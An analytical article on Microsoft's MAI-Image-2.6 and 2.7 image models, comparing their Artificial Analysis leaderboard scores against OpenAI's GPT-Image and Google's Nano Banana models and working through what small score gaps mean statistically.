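When Microsoft AI opened MAI-Image-2.6 to developers on 4 September, it also added editing with several reference images, web grounding and a choice of aspect ratios, all of which Nano Banana 2 already offered. The new model supports resolutions up to 1.5K, but Nano Banana 2's largest images still have about seven times as many pixels.

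MAI-Image-2.7 concentrated on editing. The October preview couldn't make pictures from text, according to DoNews' *微软发布MAI-Image-2.7-Preview图像编辑模型，全球排名第二*, a news item labelled as written by software. The item reports that the preview scored 1193 points on Artificial Analysis and led the next model by 24 points at changing scenes and styles. Developers couldn't build on it yet, and Palacios (2026), in *Microsoft ya tiene uno de los mejores modelos de IA*, described its use in Copilot as a future possibility.

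The finished model can both generate and edit images. Microsoft claims, according to 杨, that it can change an object's colour, material or position while keeping the rest of the picture stable. It can also produce transparent backgrounds, so designers don't have to cut out a logo or product by hand. Microsoft also launched Canvas, a workspace that runs on the Flash variant and lets people select part of a picture and replace, move or restyle it. In Foundry, both versions of MAI-Image-2.7 started as public previews, as MAI-Image-2.5 had.

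### Four points at the top

Microsoft ranked first in November with a score of 1215, against 1211 for GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, the stronger of OpenAI's models. With a 4-point lead, Microsoft's model would be expected to win 50.6% of direct comparisons between the two. Distinguishing that from an even split would take roughly 29,000 such comparisons, and models on Artificial Analysis typically have between 5,000 and 18,000 against all opponents combined. If both scores had the usual margin of error of 8 points, the true gap could be anywhere from 15 points in Microsoft's favour to 7 in OpenAI's.

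Microsoft is therefore more fairly described as level with OpenAI at editing than ahead of it. That is still a large change from June, when GPT-Image-2 led MAI-Image-2.5 by about 64 points on Arena. Microsoft also drew level with OpenAI's model at its more expensive "max" setting.

MAI-Image-2.6 ranked first for image editing on Artificial Analysis on 4 September. By 29 September, two new models from OpenAI, rather than Google, had pushed it to third. These versions of GPT-Image-2.5 scored 1181 and 1162, against 1135 for Microsoft's model. In image generation, MAI-Image-2.6 fell from second to fifth over the same 25 days, with Grok Imagine Image 2.0, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, also just above it.

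The gap to Google is wider. In September MAI-Image-2.6 led Nano Banana 2, then Google's best model on both leaderboards, by 27 points at editing and 24 at generation. Either gap means winning 53 or 54 votes in 100, and both are larger than the margins of error. For MAI-Image-2.7, Microsoft AI reports a gain of 65 points over MAI-Image-2.6 at editing, which allows a rough estimate:

```
MAI-Image-2.6 over Nano Banana 2 (September)    27
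MAI-Image-2.7 over MAI-Image-2.6 (November)   + 65
estimated lead over Nano Banana 2             = 92
```

With a 92-point lead, Microsoft's model should win about 63 edits in 100. The calculation adds gaps between models rather than subtracting scores from different months, because the whole scale shifts over time. For example, the October preview scored 1193 and ranked below GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, which had scored only 1181 in September.

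This is the first lead over Google in the MAI-Image line that an ordinary user might notice, but the Google model it beat dates from February. Nano Banana 2.1 is newer and presumably better, so the gap to Google's current model is probably smaller than 92 points. The estimate also covers only editing.

### Google's releases after June

Google's first new model after Build was Nano Banana 2 Lite, a cheap model that Business Today said generates an image in four seconds. In September it led Microsoft's cheap model, MAI-Image-2.5 Flash, by 61 points at generation but trailed it by 46 at editing. Microsoft's replacement, MAI-Image-2.6 Flash, then roughly matched Nano Banana 2 Lite at generation and increased Microsoft's editing lead to 82 points, which equates to winning about 62 of 100 comparisons.

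In image generation, Nano Banana 2 Lite scored within 6 points of Nano Banana Pro. Over the summer, Google therefore gained a faster model of nearly the same quality, but its best quality did not improve.

Google responded more directly with Nano Banana 2.1. When it moved its Pics program to the model in November, it promised more realistic images, cleaner text and more precise edits, and Gangwar reported that unrequested changes had become less likely. Microsoft made almost the same promise for MAI-Image-2.7 a day after Google began the switch. Both companies were evidently still trying to stop their models from making changes users hadn't requested. Google's description of its own model doesn't establish which company made more progress.

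Google may be preparing a larger update. In October, gen-ai.news' *Google is preparing Nano Banana 3 Pro upgrade* (2026) reported that TestingCatalog had found references in Google's code to an image model called GemPix 3 Pro, built on Gemini 4 Argon. The article says Google will probably sell it as Nano Banana 3 Pro. It also wrongly describes Nano Banana as a brand for AI that runs on phones, so only the code references deserve much weight. They suggest that Google is working on such a model, but don't show when it will arrive or how good it will be.

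Nano Banana Pro was three days short of a year old when Microsoft released MAI-Image-2.7, and Google doesn't appear to have launched its successor, Nano Banana 3 Pro, by early December.
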